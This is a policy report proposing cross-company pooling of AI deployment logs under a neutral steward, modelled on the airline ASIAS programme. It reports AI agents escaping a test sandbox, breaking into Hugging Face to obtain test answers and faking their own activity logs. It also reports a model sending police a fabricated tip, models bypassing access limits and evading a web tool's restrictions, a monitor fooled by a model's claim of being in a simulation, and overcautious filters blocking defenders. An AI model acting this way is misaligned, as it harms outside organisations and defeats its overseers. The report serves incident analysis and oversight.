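# Pooling AI deployment logs across companies through a trusted steward, on the model of airline safety data

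## What is proposed, and the airline data pool it copies

Airlines in the United States give flight-recorder data and their crews' safety reports to the MITRE Corporation, a neutral non-profit organisation, through the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) programme, which has run since 2007. MITRE analyses all the airlines' data together and looks for hazards that would be hard to find in any one airline's records. Under the proposal, companies that build or use AI models would likewise let one trusted body analyse their logs and failure data together. Nobody has built such a body, so for now much of the evidence on whether it could study failures that no company can see alone has to come from aviation.

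The pool would draw on deployment telemetry, the records an AI system produces in use: conversations, safety flags, error counts, usage volumes and agent traces. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as searching files or running code, and its trace is the step-by-step record of what it read, decided and did. A developer trains a model, and a deployer uses one in a product or in its own work. A bank that runs a customer-service assistant on another company's model is a deployer, and so is a developer that sells its own chatbot. Either becomes a contributor by supplying telemetry to the pool. The steward is the body that holds or queries the pool and analyses it for the contributors. The arrangement still counts as a pool if the data stay on each company's machines and the steward sends queries to them and combines the results.

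### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where people publish AI models and datasets. The company made the intrusion public on 16 July. Its staff had a log of more than 17,000 events from the attack and could reconstruct what had happened on their own systems, but when they wrote Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) they did not know which model had powered the agents. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack during an internal test of their hacking ability. The models had found a way out of the closed test environment onto the internet, then broken into Hugging Face's systems to get the answers to the test. OpenAI's security team had also noticed anomalous activity at its end. Each company had evidence of only part of the event, and nobody could combine the evidence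 until the two teams got in touch.

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, said at a hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The requirement covers a limited set of events that happen outside an evaluation, and the breach started inside one. The public learned the details because OpenAI published them and let in outside investigators, who agreed in return not to examine some questions, including how well the company's safeguards had worked. OpenAI did notify the European authorities, but European rules do not require developers to share lessons routinely across the industry, as the research organisation GovAI noted in September in *Improving Frontier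 AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reported on 16 November that the state's attorney general had sued the company and called the attack "entirely foreseeable".

This case gives the argument only limited support. The agents were taking a test inside OpenAI, so a pool that took in only customer-facing telemetry would have missed them. To catch such incidents, a pool would have to include what developers' models do in-house. Even then, a steward could analyse only what the records contain, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the breach and found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity records.

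A pool might have had a better chance of detecting the smaller events around the breach. When OpenAI's staff searched their logs, they identified a small number of cases, some from other tests, in which models had found and used login credentials exposed on the public internet. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their AI systems had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Each company searched its own records, and only after a public scandal. A steward would exist to answer questions such as whether the same behaviour was occurring at several developers in the spring, and whether it was becoming more common.

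In this report, an incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or crossed a limit set for it. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. If an agent issues a command that would wipe a customer's database, the event is a near miss if a permission check blocks the command and an incident if there is no check. Usage varies. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts near misses as a type of incident and calls the other type "harm events". It reserves "hazard" for the underlying condition that makes either possible, which in the example is the agent's ability to delete data it should not be able to delete. The definition matters once a legislature requires "incidents" to be reported, because it can determine whether near misses must be reported too. GovAI wants mandatory reporting to cover near misses,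 as well as events during training, evaluation and internal use.

### Reporting, sharing and pooling

People often speak of "sharing safety data" as if it were one activity. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, tried to untangle part of this in May 2026 in a brief, the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). (Incident response, the last item in the title, is the work of containing an incident and recovering from it, and does not concern a pool directly.)

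The Forum describes incident reporting as a formal notice to a government authority that a qualifying event has occurred. The law usually requires the notice, and information goes only from the company to the authority, for oversight. Which events get reported depends on where the authority sets the threshold, as the Hugging Face case showed. The Forum prefers narrow thresholds, arguing that broad ones produce so many reports that serious cases get lost. It accepts that near misses and other early signs may still matter for safety, but thinks voluntary channels are better suited to bringing them out.

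The Forum calls such a channel "information sharing". Developers, researchers and governments continuously share with one another what they have learned, before anything has gone badly wrong. The Forum's own members do this under an agreement they signed in March 2025. They exchange findings, such as a trick someone at one company has discovered for getting around a model's safeguards.

The Forum also warns against mixing information sharing with mandatory reporting, because companies will rationally limit what they share if taking part in a sharing forum can trigger a duty to report. Wei and Heim reached a similar conclusion after studying reporting systems in nine industries, including nuclear power, aviation and healthcare. A system can be designed for learning, accountability or, in theory, both, but they found that systems that do both are rare because the two aims tend to require opposite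 designs. Pilots, for example, are less likely to report their own mistakes if they expect to be fined for them.

Pooling routine telemetry differs from both reporting and sharing, and the Forum's brief does not cover it. Reporting and sharing both require somebody to notice a problem and decide that it is worth passing on. A pool takes in the ordinary record, including sessions in which nothing went wrong. Those sessions add to the storage and privacy burden, but analysts need them to measure exposure, which is the amount of use, in sessions, tasks or tool calls, against which they count failures.

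Comparing companies' incident reports requires knowing their exposure, meaning how many tasks their agents carried out. In a hypothetical month, Company A reports 40 cases of an agent deleting files it should have left alone, and Company B reports 10. A's agents carried out 4 million tasks that month and B's carried out 200,000, so B's rate of incidents per task is five times A's, even though A reported four times as many cases.

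- Company A: 40 ÷ 4,000,000 = 1 deletion per 100,000 tasks
- Company B: 10 ÷ 200,000 = 5 deletions per 100,000 tasks

B's agents fail five times as often. Nor could anyone tell from reports alone whether a rise from 40 to 80 the next month meant a worse model, twice as many customers, or a safety team that had become more diligent about writing things down. (The comparison still assumes that the two companies' tasks are alike and that both count deletions in the same way, which real companies would not do without a good deal of prior work.)

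Public databases of AI incidents have this weakness too. Volunteers and researchers submit cases to collections such as the AI Incident Database, and editors filter them into a useful catalogue of what can go wrong. Wei and Heim point out that these collections lack buy-in from industry and often lack the information people would need to learn from the cases. The collections also have no exposure data, so nobody can calculate incident rates from them.

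### How ASIAS works

ASIAS grew out of an earlier effort to reduce airline accidents. In 1996 two crashes, ValuJet 592 and TWA 800, killed 340 people, and the next year a White House commission told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, to cut the fatal accident rate by 80% within a decade. Government and industry set up a joint body, the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), which studied past accidents, worked out what would have prevented them and promoted those changes. In 2007 CAST reported that the fatal accident rate had fallen by 83%. ASIAS received its charter that autumn, according to its published timeline. Most of the decline therefore came before the data pool, although advocates of pooling sometimes cite the safety record of US airlines as if the pool had produced it. Pooling looks more like a way to keep finding hazards when there are few crashes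 left to study.

The fullest public description of how the airline data pool works is a 2013 audit by the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, *FAA’s Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress*. The process starts with two confidential sources inside each airline. One is Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA), a programme under which airlines gather the digital data that recorders collect on every equipped flight. The other is the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), under which pilots and other employees report their own safety violations to the airline and the FAA without fear of legal or disciplinary reprisal. The recorders show what the aircraft did, and the reports add the crew's account of what they saw and why they acted as they did. Both programmes are voluntary, and the FAA cannot make an airline hand over the results.

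Before an airline submits data, it removes details that identify the crew and the company. (The ASIAS website now describes de-identification as part of the programme's own intake, so MITRE may now do some of this work.) The airline also signs a memorandum of understanding with MITRE that sets out who may collect, store, use and share the data. Under the present terms, the airline keeps ownership of its data, and no other participant can access it directly. The programme's guiding principles limit the data's use to system-wide safety issues and rule out using it for punishment.

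It is less clear how anonymous the airlines are to MITRE itself. The auditors describe a web portal where an airline can see its own data and compare its performance with an aggregate of similar airlines. To show each airline its own data, MITRE must be able to tell which data belong to which airline. De-identification in ASIAS therefore seems mainly to hide the airlines from one another and from the regulator, and the airlines seem simply to trust the steward. AI companies would have to trust their steward in the same way if their pool offered this service.

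MITRE then combines the confidential data with other sources. In early 2013 the programme drew on 142 non-confidential databases and similar sources, such as accident records and reports of mechanical trouble, many of which the FAA also publishes on a separate website. In 2015 the participants agreed to let MITRE match records by individual flight, linking a crew's report to the recorder data and radar track. ASIAS says this matching made possible a 2021 study of abnormal signals from the radio system that guides aircraft down to the runway.

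Others choose the questions MITRE studies. In the arrangement the auditors described, an Executive Board of FAA offices, NASA, airlines, manufacturers and labour organisations oversaw all use of the data. The Board assigned teams to carry out studies, approved every analysis and decided where the findings went. In 2024 ASIAS became part of a wider body, the United States Aerospace Safety Team, which is now responsible for safeguarding participants' trust and checking the integrity and relevance of each analysis. Contributors still sit on the group that oversees the steward's use of the data, so a pilots' union that fears disciplinary use of the recordings can object before a study begins.

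The FAA's plan for the programme listed five kinds of analysis:

- Vulnerability discovery is the search for accident precursors that nobody has identified before.
- A directed study goes into one topic in depth because the participants take an interest in it.
- Known-risk monitoring keeps a continuous watch on hazards that everybody already recognises.
- Safety enhancement assessments provide measures of a hazard and of the steps that industry and government take against it.
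- Benchmarks give an industry-wide norm against which an airline can compare itself. The first ones came out in 2010.

Monitoring, assessments and benchmarks all depend on rates, so ASIAS needs data from the millions of routine flights as well as the alarming ones. Vulnerability discovery is the most ambitious item on the list and the closest to what people hope for from an AI pool, but it has also been the slowest to mature.

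After the Board approved a finding about commercial flights, the finding went to CAST, which decided whether industry or government should act. A change that CAST adopts is called a "safety enhancement". In 2014 CAST adopted the first safety enhancements that were based entirely on ASIAS data and not prompted by an accident or incident. They dealt with aircraft straying from their assigned routes after take-off. FAA inspectors mostly had no access to the confidential data.

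Europe has built a similar program. *D4S COSCAP SEA Introduction Briefing Data4Safety*, a slide deck from the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA), shows a steering board that validates the work and lists nearly the same products as the American program: metrics, directed studies, blind benchmarking and vulnerability discovery.

### The terrain warnings in Northern California

The first ASIAS study, for example, looked at cockpit alarms in Northern California. Airliners carry a terrain awareness and warning system, which sounds an alarm when the aircraft seems to be in danger of flying into the ground. Reports of wrong, nuisance or overly cautious alarms were increasing in the region. Such alarms are a safety problem because a crew that has heard many of them may hesitate when an alarm is real.

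A single airline's safety staff would have had some reports of these alarms from its own pilots, flying its own aircraft types on its own routes. The cause might have been faulty equipment, a habit of the crews, or the terrain and approach paths in that region, and one airline's data would do little to separate these. If crews at several airlines, in different aircraft, get the same alarm in the same place, the place becomes the likely explanation. The steward is useful because this comparison requires data from competing airlines.

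ASIAS took up the question as a directed study and finished it in 2008. The findings helped identify other places across the country, beyond the region where the complaint began, where the alarms sounded often. In 2009 CAST adopted safety enhancements based on the analysis, three of them by ASIAS's count. According to the auditors, one aimed to reduce or eliminate terrain alerts.

The study supports a fairly modest claim, that a complaint can lead to analysis and then to an agreed fix, and that this can happen within about two years of the programme's start. It does not measure how many accidents were avoided. The question also came from people in the system, not from an algorithm searching the data. The auditors found the same of the early programme in general, which examined topics the participants had picked and did not predict new risks.

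AI safety filters can produce false alarms much like the false terrain warnings in aircraft, as the Hugging Face breach showed. When the company's staff tried to analyse the attack log with leading commercial models, the providers' filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff switched to a model they could run on their own machines, but they could not tell how often other defenders were blocked, by which providers, or on what kinds of work. A steward with telemetry from several developers could work out what share of security requests were blocked and find where the false alarms cluster. This would be the same kind of analysis as the Northern California study, with types of task in place of locations. Someone would still have to decide which of the blocked requests were legitimate,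 and the wording of a request may not be enough to tell.

### Growth and coverage

The auditors counted 11 member airlines in 2007 and 44 at the start of 2013. Those 44 accounted for 95% of operations among carriers that mainly run scheduled services with larger aircraft. ASIAS puts the 2007 figure at seven, the number of airlines that had signed memoranda when the programme received its charter.

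The 95% figure measures membership, and an airline counted towards it even if it supplied only part of its data. Of the 44 members, 39 submitted pilots' reports and 24 submitted flight-recorder data, with 12 more preparing to submit recorder data. The programme had access to over 136,000 crew reports and to recorder data from more than 9 million flights, but the recorder data covered only about 41% of operations. MITRE considered the sample large enough to represent the airlines as a whole when analysing safety trends. It was more concerned that some aircraft types that made between 100,000 and 360,000 flights a year were missing from the recorder data.

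The gaps were wider outside the airlines. Private and recreational flying has an accident rate many times that of commercial aviation, yet in March 2013 only a few operators from outside the large airlines contributed, including two corporate operators and two flight schools. The pool had begun with the safest and best-equipped part of the industry, where data were easiest to get. An AI pool could easily begin the same way. A handful of large developers might contribute data covering most of the world's AI usage by volume, while a small deployer that has connected an agent to a hospital's scheduling system and has no safety team remains outside.

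A second audit (Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, 2021) found that by September 2020 ASIAS had data from 41 airlines, which according to the FAA represented 99% of air carrier operations. (The number of airlines can fall while their share of operations grows, because mergers reduce the count.) The audit also found that the FAA had no robust process for prioritising requests for analysis. The FAA's 2013 plan had scheduled the ability to predict risks before an incident in steps up to 2018, but this had slipped to 2025. ASIAS's own timeline entry for 2025 records the start of work on a modernised system. The predictive part was therefore still unfinished after 18 years, even with willing members and standard recorders. Anyone who promises early warning from pooled AI logs within a year or two should explain why it would take less time than it has for airlines.

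The newest membership figures are larger but cover different groups. ASIAS says that over 220 operators, now including private aviation and helicopter operators, have signed memoranda, and that it had more than 275 stakeholders of all kinds in 2025. Neither figure measures the share of flights. For that, the relevant figure is the FAA's 99% from 2020.

The table sets each part of ASIAS beside what an AI pool would need in its place.

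| Part of ASIAS | AI counterpart | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flight-recorder data from routine flights | Routine deployment telemetry, including agent traces | Companies keep logs; no steward analyses them together |
| Voluntary crew reports, with protection from reprisal | Reports of incidents and near misses from staff and deployers | Public databases accept reports; a protected industry programme does not exist |
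| Removal of crew and company names before submission | Removal of details that point to users and companies | Does not exist as a common standard |
| Memorandum between each participant and MITRE | Contract between each contributor and the steward | Does not exist; the Frontier Model Forum's agreement covers findings |
| MITRE | An independent steward | Does not exist |
| Executive Board, now the US Aerospace Safety Team | A board, with contributors on it, that approves each analysis | Does not exist |
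| Five kinds of analysis on pooled data | The same kinds of analysis on telemetry from several companies | Does not exist |
| Commercial Aviation Safety Team | A joint team of industry and government that decides on fixes | Does not exist |

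## What AI companies record, and what a pool would collect

AI companies already record much of what a pool would need, but several organisations often hold the records of a single task, and they delete many of those records within 30 days. What a steward could learn depends on which organisations contribute and how much of each record they share.

### One task and its records

Suppose an online shop runs a customer-service agent on another company's model, which it rents through a cloud host. A customer writes that a lamp arrived broken and asks the shop to refund it and to cancel a second lamp that has not shipped. The shop's software adds its standing instructions and sends everything to the model. The agent looks up the account with a tool (a program that an agent can call), finds two open orders and requests a refund of $240. The shop lets the agent refund up to $100 by itself, so an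 employee has to approve the request, and a payment company then returns the money. The agent then cancels the wrong order, a birthday present. The order system reports that the cancellation succeeded, and the agent tells the customer that both requests are done.

The table shows what the software could log. A safety classifier is a program that checks text for signs of misuse, and tokens are the fragments of words that models process and generate.

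| Point in the task | What the software can log | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The customer's message, the shop's instructions, the time | The shop; also the developer or cloud host, if its terms allow |
| Model call | Model version, settings, response, number of tokens | The shop; also the developer or cloud host, if its terms allow |
| Safety check | The classifier's category and severity | The developer, and sometimes the shop |
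| Tool call | Name of the tool, what the agent sent, what came back | The shop; the payment company keeps its own record |
| Permission and approval | The $100 limit, the employee's decision, the time it took | The shop |
| Outcome | The complaint about the present, the replacement order | The shop, often in a separate complaints system |

The outcome is the hardest part to connect to the rest. When the customer calls two days later about the missing present, an employee enters the complaint in a system that may have no link to the agent's trace. If the developer kept anything, it looks like an ordinary session. The shop knows that an order went wrong, but may not know that the model behind its agent changed that week. A pool that collected only developers' logs would therefore contain many model calls and very few outcomes, which is a good reason to include deployers too.

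Who holds the record of a model call depends on how the shop buys the model. Anthropic's *API and data retention* explains that Anthropic handles the data on its own platform, while Amazon handles the data on its Bedrock service, where any retained data stay. Tool use spreads the records across more places. If an agent operates a computer by looking at screenshots, the screenshots stay on the customer's side. OpenAI warns its customers that if an agent calls an outside company's tool server, that company's retention policy applies to whatever the agent sent.

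### How long the records last

By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days. These can contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs. Some features also store data to work, and OpenAI's service for running agents keeps that data until the customer deletes it. Customers with OpenAI's approval can have their content left out of the abuse-monitoring logs, an arrangement called zero data retention.

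Under its current developer platform terms, Anthropic does not keep the content of conversations by default, except with its most capable models, for which it requires 30 days of retention. (As recently as June, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* described deletion within 30 days as the platform's standard.) If an automated system flags a session, Anthropic may keep it for up to two years. Transcripts on its hosted agent service stay until the customer deletes them. Business customers can retrieve some transcripts of sessions on employees' own machines for compliance purposes, and these transcripts stay for six years by default.

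These differences would distort a pool built from old records. A steward that asked in December for sessions from the summer would get the flagged ones and those from hosted agents, but few of the ordinary short calls. Failures would look far more common than they were, because the uneventful sessions that make up most of the usage would have been deleted. The steward would have to collect records continuously, or at least have contributors count their sessions before deleting them.

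The 30-day rule for the strongest models began with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says the rule exists because some misuse can be detected only across many requests. For example, a person who wants help with a cyberattack can split the work into harmless-looking pieces and spread them over several accounts. Many customers in regulated industries found the rule hard to accept because they have their own duties of confidentiality.

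Both companies have responded by leaving the logs with the customer. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026) previews a system in which software looks for patterns across a customer's interactions and OpenAI's staff learn only the category and severity of an alert. The content stays on the customer's infrastructure, or OpenAI stores it encrypted with keys the customer holds. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar arrangement, worked out with more than 100 customers, in which monitoring data can stay in the customer's cloud account and the customer's own reviewers receive any flags.

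This arrangement makes pooling harder. A developer cannot contribute conversations that it cannot read, so a steward would need an agreement with each bank or hospital, or would have to send its queries to storage that those customers control. But a record does exist somewhere, at least for a while, whereas under strict zero retention the developer would have none.

### What the logs leave out

Some use of AI models never appears in the developer's logs. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, and run it privately. Hugging Face's staff did this to analyse the July attack, so only Hugging Face could have had a record of that work. If a criminal runs a downloaded model at home, only the criminal could have a record, and a voluntary pool is unlikely to receive it.

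AI companies keep usage counts more often than they keep content. Even under zero retention, Anthropic may keep usage statistics from Claude Code, its programming agent, if the customer has metrics logging switched on. OpenAI's terms also treat usage data separately from what customers write. A steward could therefore know that a bank's agents carried out 50,000 tasks in a month without having the text of any of them.

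Some failures look like successes in the logs. The cancelled birthday present produced no error message, safety flag or refused permission, and the log shows a tool call that worked. An agent that drops an important clause when summarising a contract leaves an equally clean record. Someone outside the system has to notice these mistakes, and many probably never get noticed, so any count of failures from telemetry is better read as a minimum.

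### Logs that nobody has read

On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model made up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carried them out. One page was about a homicide and had a tip form. The model wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," then claimed to recall seeing someone matching the description near the street named on the page, although the page gave no description of a suspect.

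Anthropic found the tip in late September and told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) takes the October date from the department's statement. The police called the delay "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The harm was small because a spam flag had kept the tip from reaching investigators.

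The record existed the whole time, but it may have gone unnoticed partly because the model had broken no explicit rule. Anthropic had told it never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms. A program checking the log against those instructions could easily have found no violation. If the same thing had happened in a customer's session under a 30-day retention limit, and no classifier had flagged it, the transcript would have been deleted by mid-August.

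Anthropic's own account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), lists the tip in one of four groups of cases. In the other three, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request. It also switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

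In an earlier search, after the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic checked roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which its models had got onto the internet and broken into real systems. It found three and reported them on 30 July. The search had missed a set of transcripts, which was discovered in August when staff were preparing material for METR, the outside evaluator. Those transcripts contained a fourth break-in, from January.

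Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. That is fairly reassuring about break-ins of this kind, but a search that starts from signs of internet access would not find a badly summarised contract.

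Automated reviewers also make mistakes. Anthropic tested new monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, on the transcripts of the break-ins. The monitors missed the most worrying case, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository. The model had repeatedly written that it was inside a simulation, and the monitors accepted this. Anthropic's staff had at first made a similar mistake, and later withdrew their claim that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. A steward would do well to give more weight to what an agent did than to the reasons it wrote down.

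### Four levels of data

A pool could ask its contributors for raw conversations, traces without the text, records of single events, or just counts. The Philadelphia tip is a useful test of each option because it was a real failure that no alarm detected.

**Raw conversations** contain everything the user, the model and the tools wrote. Only at this level could an analyst see that the tip was invented, because the evidence is in the wording. Raw text also lets analysts look for kinds of failure that nobody has named yet, and return to old sessions with a new question. It is the most sensitive level by a long way, and the one that customers' contracts most often rule out. (Software can summarise conversations so that no person has to read them, which gives up some detail for privacy.)

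**Traces** without the text record the order of the steps, the tools, the permissions, the timings and the errors. An analyst would see that an agent opened a page on a police website and submitted a form, which is enough reason to ask the contributor for a closer look. Analysts can also use traces to study sequences of actions, such as whether agents that are denied permission often try another way to reach the same goal, without reading customers' text. But a trace cannot show whether the user wanted the action.

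**Event records** each describe one incident or near miss in fixed fields. The tip would have had no such record until late September, because somebody has to notice a failure before describing it. Once a steward has a few hundred records, it can compare which tools are involved, which controls stopped the damage and how long detection took.

**Counts** are totals of sessions, tasks, tool calls, flags and errors, split by week and model version. The tip would appear in them as one more form submission. Counts alone don't explain why something happened, but they measure exposure, the amount of activity needed to turn event records into rates. They can also reveal changes, such as agents submitting twice as many forms after a model update.

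Counts and event records together would be enough for a steward to compare failure rates, and they are the data companies could most easily supply under present contracts. But they would mostly cover failures that the companies had already found. To discover new ones, the steward would need traces and, in some cases, the text.

### A sample event record

The record below describes the cancelled birthday present. The format is invented, since no pool has set one.

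| Field | Sample value | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Record number | 000417 | Steward |
| Contributor | Code 14 | Steward |
| Week | 7–13 September 2026 | Shop |
| Setting | Retail customer service | Shop |
| Model and version | Example Model 5.1 | Shop or developer |
| Operation | Tool call | Shop |
| Tool | Order system, with power to change orders | Shop |
| Permission | Agent may cancel orders without approval | Shop |
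| Human approval | None at this step | Shop |
| Safety flags | None | Developer |
| Result from the tool | Success | Shop or tool provider |
| What went wrong | Allowed action, wrong target | Shop's reviewer |
| Class | Incident | Shop's reviewer |
| Harm | One present late; replacement cost $60 | Shop |
| How found | Customer's complaint | Shop |
| Time until found | 2 days | Shop |
| Exposure | 61,000 tasks by this agent that week | Shop |

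The shop can fill in nearly every row, while the developer can supply little beyond the model version and the safety flags. Reviewers are most likely to disagree about the "What went wrong" row. One may blame the agent for choosing the wrong order, and another may blame the customer for a vague request, so contributors would need shared definitions and worked examples before anyone added up their records.

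A steward would search for patterns such as a tool reporting "success" on an action that a reviewer marked "wrong target". If a third of the harmful events at each of six companies fit this pattern, error counts at all six would leave out a third of the harmful events.

### Logging standards and the flight recorder

Some of these fields already have standard names. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for recording what software does, has conventions for generative AI. They treat each operation as a "span", a timed record with labelled fields. A span for a model call has fields for the type of operation (`gen_ai.operation.name`), the model (`gen_ai.request.model`) and the number of tokens. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* extends the scheme to agents. A sample record from the database company Greptime (2026) shows the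 creation of an agent called "support-router".

The conventions leave out prompts and responses unless the user chooses to record them, so software that follows the conventions with default settings produces something close to a trace without the text, which is convenient for a pool. Anthropic is also testing an export of such records to any service the customer chooses. In principle, a deployer could have them sent to a steward as well.

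The standard is still unsettled. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* had the status "Development" in April 2026. OpenObserve, a company that sells monitoring software, considers the core fields for chat ready for everyday use but those for agents still evolving. A pool would probably have to define its own fields for permissions, human approvals and real-world outcomes, the fields that matter most for safety.

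People sometimes call agent logs the flight recorders of AI. For airliners built after 19 August 2002, Federal Aviation Administration rules require flight recorders to capture 88 parameters, such as airspeed, altitude and heading, and specify the range, accuracy and sampling interval of each. The recorder must keep at least the last 25 hours of data. Airlines can record more, but analysts can count on this minimum and can compare readings from different airlines.

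Agent logs have no such minimum. OpenTelemetry's conventions are voluntary, and several of the fields are free text. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* defines an agent's name as a human-readable label that the application provides, so two companies with identical agents may log them under unrelated names. Flight recorders also store instrument readings, whereas an agent's trace contains text that the agent wrote and can fake, as happened in the Hugging Face breach. The nearest thing to an instrument reading is the tool provider's record, such as the payment company's entry for a refund, because the agent normally cannot edit it.

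### What usage studies have drawn from logs

Researchers have already studied logs on a large scale, mostly to find out what people use AI for. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues used automated tools to classify messages from about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations, so no researcher read them. They found that the share of messages unrelated to work had grown from 53% to more than 70% in a year. The sample came from consumer accounts at one developer and left out business customers, whose agents are most likely to have access to a payment system or a patient's file.

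A few studies cover several developers. In *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023), Zheng, Chiang, Sheng and colleagues published the full text of a million conversations with 25 models. They could publish the text because the conversations took place on their own free website, where many visitors were hobbyists and researchers trying out models. This is the closest precedent for a pool of raw conversations, but nobody involved had a customer's secrets to protect.

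The largest study across developers comes from OpenRouter, a company that passes its customers' requests on to hundreds of models through a single interface. *State of AI* (2025), by Aubakirova, Atallah, Clark and colleagues, analysed records of more than 100 trillion tokens. The study used metadata, such as the model, the time and the number of tokens, and took topics from an automated classification of about 0.25% of the prompts. Because every request passed through OpenRouter, the records already had a common format, and competing developers did not have to share their logs.

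Programming made up more than half of the tokens on OpenRouter by late 2025, whereas Chatterji and colleagues had found that it accounted for only 4.2% of ChatGPT messages. Much of the gap must come from the customers, since OpenRouter serves mainly software developers. Some comes from the unit of measurement, because one long coding session can use as many tokens as hundreds of short questions. A steward would also have to choose a unit whenever it calculated a failure rate, and an agent that looks safe per token may look much worse per task. OpenRouter's records can show that a model called a tool, but not whether the call did what the user wanted.

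## What pooling adds, and how to compare unlike deployments

Some failures are so rare that a single company sees one case, or none, and cannot tell a pattern from a fluke. Pooling several companies' sessions makes a second case more likely. The total is only meaningful if the companies have the failure in common and count it the same way, and it took years to get airlines to count the same way.

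### A failure that occurs once in 50 million sessions

Suppose a failure occurs on average once in 50 million sessions, whichever company runs the agent. In one month, Company A has 20 million sessions, Company B has 60 million and Company C has 120 million. The expected number of cases is then 0.4 at Company A, 1.2 at Company B and 2.4 at Company C, or 4 across all three.

The actual number varies by chance. If the failures are independent of one another, it follows the Poisson distribution, the standard description of how counts of rare events vary. When the expected count is λ, the chance of no cases is e^(−λ), where e is about 2.718, and the chance of exactly one is λ × e^(−λ). Whatever remains is the chance of two or more:

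P(at least 2) = 1 − e^(−λ) − λ × e^(−λ)

Company A's chance of seeing at least two cases is 1 − 0.670 − 0.268, or about 6%. Two is a useful threshold because an analyst can then look for what the cases have in common.

| | Sessions | Expected cases | Chance of none | Chance of at least two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 20 million | 0.4 | 67% | 6% |
| Company B | 60 million | 1.2 | 30% | 34% |
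| Company C | 120 million | 2.4 | 9% | 69% |
| Pool | 200 million | 4.0 | 2% | 91% |

The table makes pooling look somewhat more useful than it is. The chance that at least one of the three companies sees two cases alone is already 81%, so pooling adds only ten percentage points to the chance that somebody notices. It adds far more when use is spread across more companies. If ten companies had 20 million sessions each, the pool's chance would still be 91%, but the chance that at least one company saw two cases alone would be 47%. On these numbers, small deployers have more to gain from a pool than the few largest developers do.

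Much of the benefit of a pool is speed. Company A could also wait ten months and collect 200 million sessions of its own. An airline can wait because it flies the same aircraft for decades. An AI company may replace its model within weeks, and by the tenth month it would be adding up the failures of several models.

A company that has seen no failures can still estimate an upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of getting through n sessions without a failure is about e^(−pn), which drops to 5% when pn reaches 3. So after n sessions with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n. For Company A, with 20 million sessions, the bound is one in 6.7 million, more than seven times the true rate. If the whole pool went a month without a failure, the bound would fall to one in 67 million.

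Sampling sessions does not work for failures this rare. A 1% sample of the 200 million sessions would contain 0.04 expected cases, so a steward looking for this failure would need a check inexpensive enough to run on every session. The Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit that promotes air safety, reported that specialists at the FAA and Congress's auditors disagreed about sampling airline data. The specialists thought valid samples from some airlines were enough to reflect the risks in the whole system, while the auditors wanted wider collection. The specialists have a good case for common hazards.

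*Achieving Global Safety Data Aggregation and Processing* (Mwendwa, 2021), written for MITRE, applies the argument from rarity to the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice within five months. Each airline, country and manufacturer had only a small number of flights in which to spot anomalies, and Mwendwa thinks a model trained jointly on all of these flights could have helped identify the problem in advance. This is plausible but hypothetical. ASIAS, the US pool, already existed, and it lists its own study of the 737 MAX under 2019, the year of the second crash. Both crashes also involved foreign airlines, whose flights were outside that pool.

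Developers can also estimate rare failures by testing the model more efficiently. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated how likely each test prompt was to produce a harmful answer, even if it had not yet done so, and extrapolated from the ten highest probabilities to much larger numbers of prompts. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, save effort by repeatedly shifting the sampling towards half-written answers that look likely to end in the failure.

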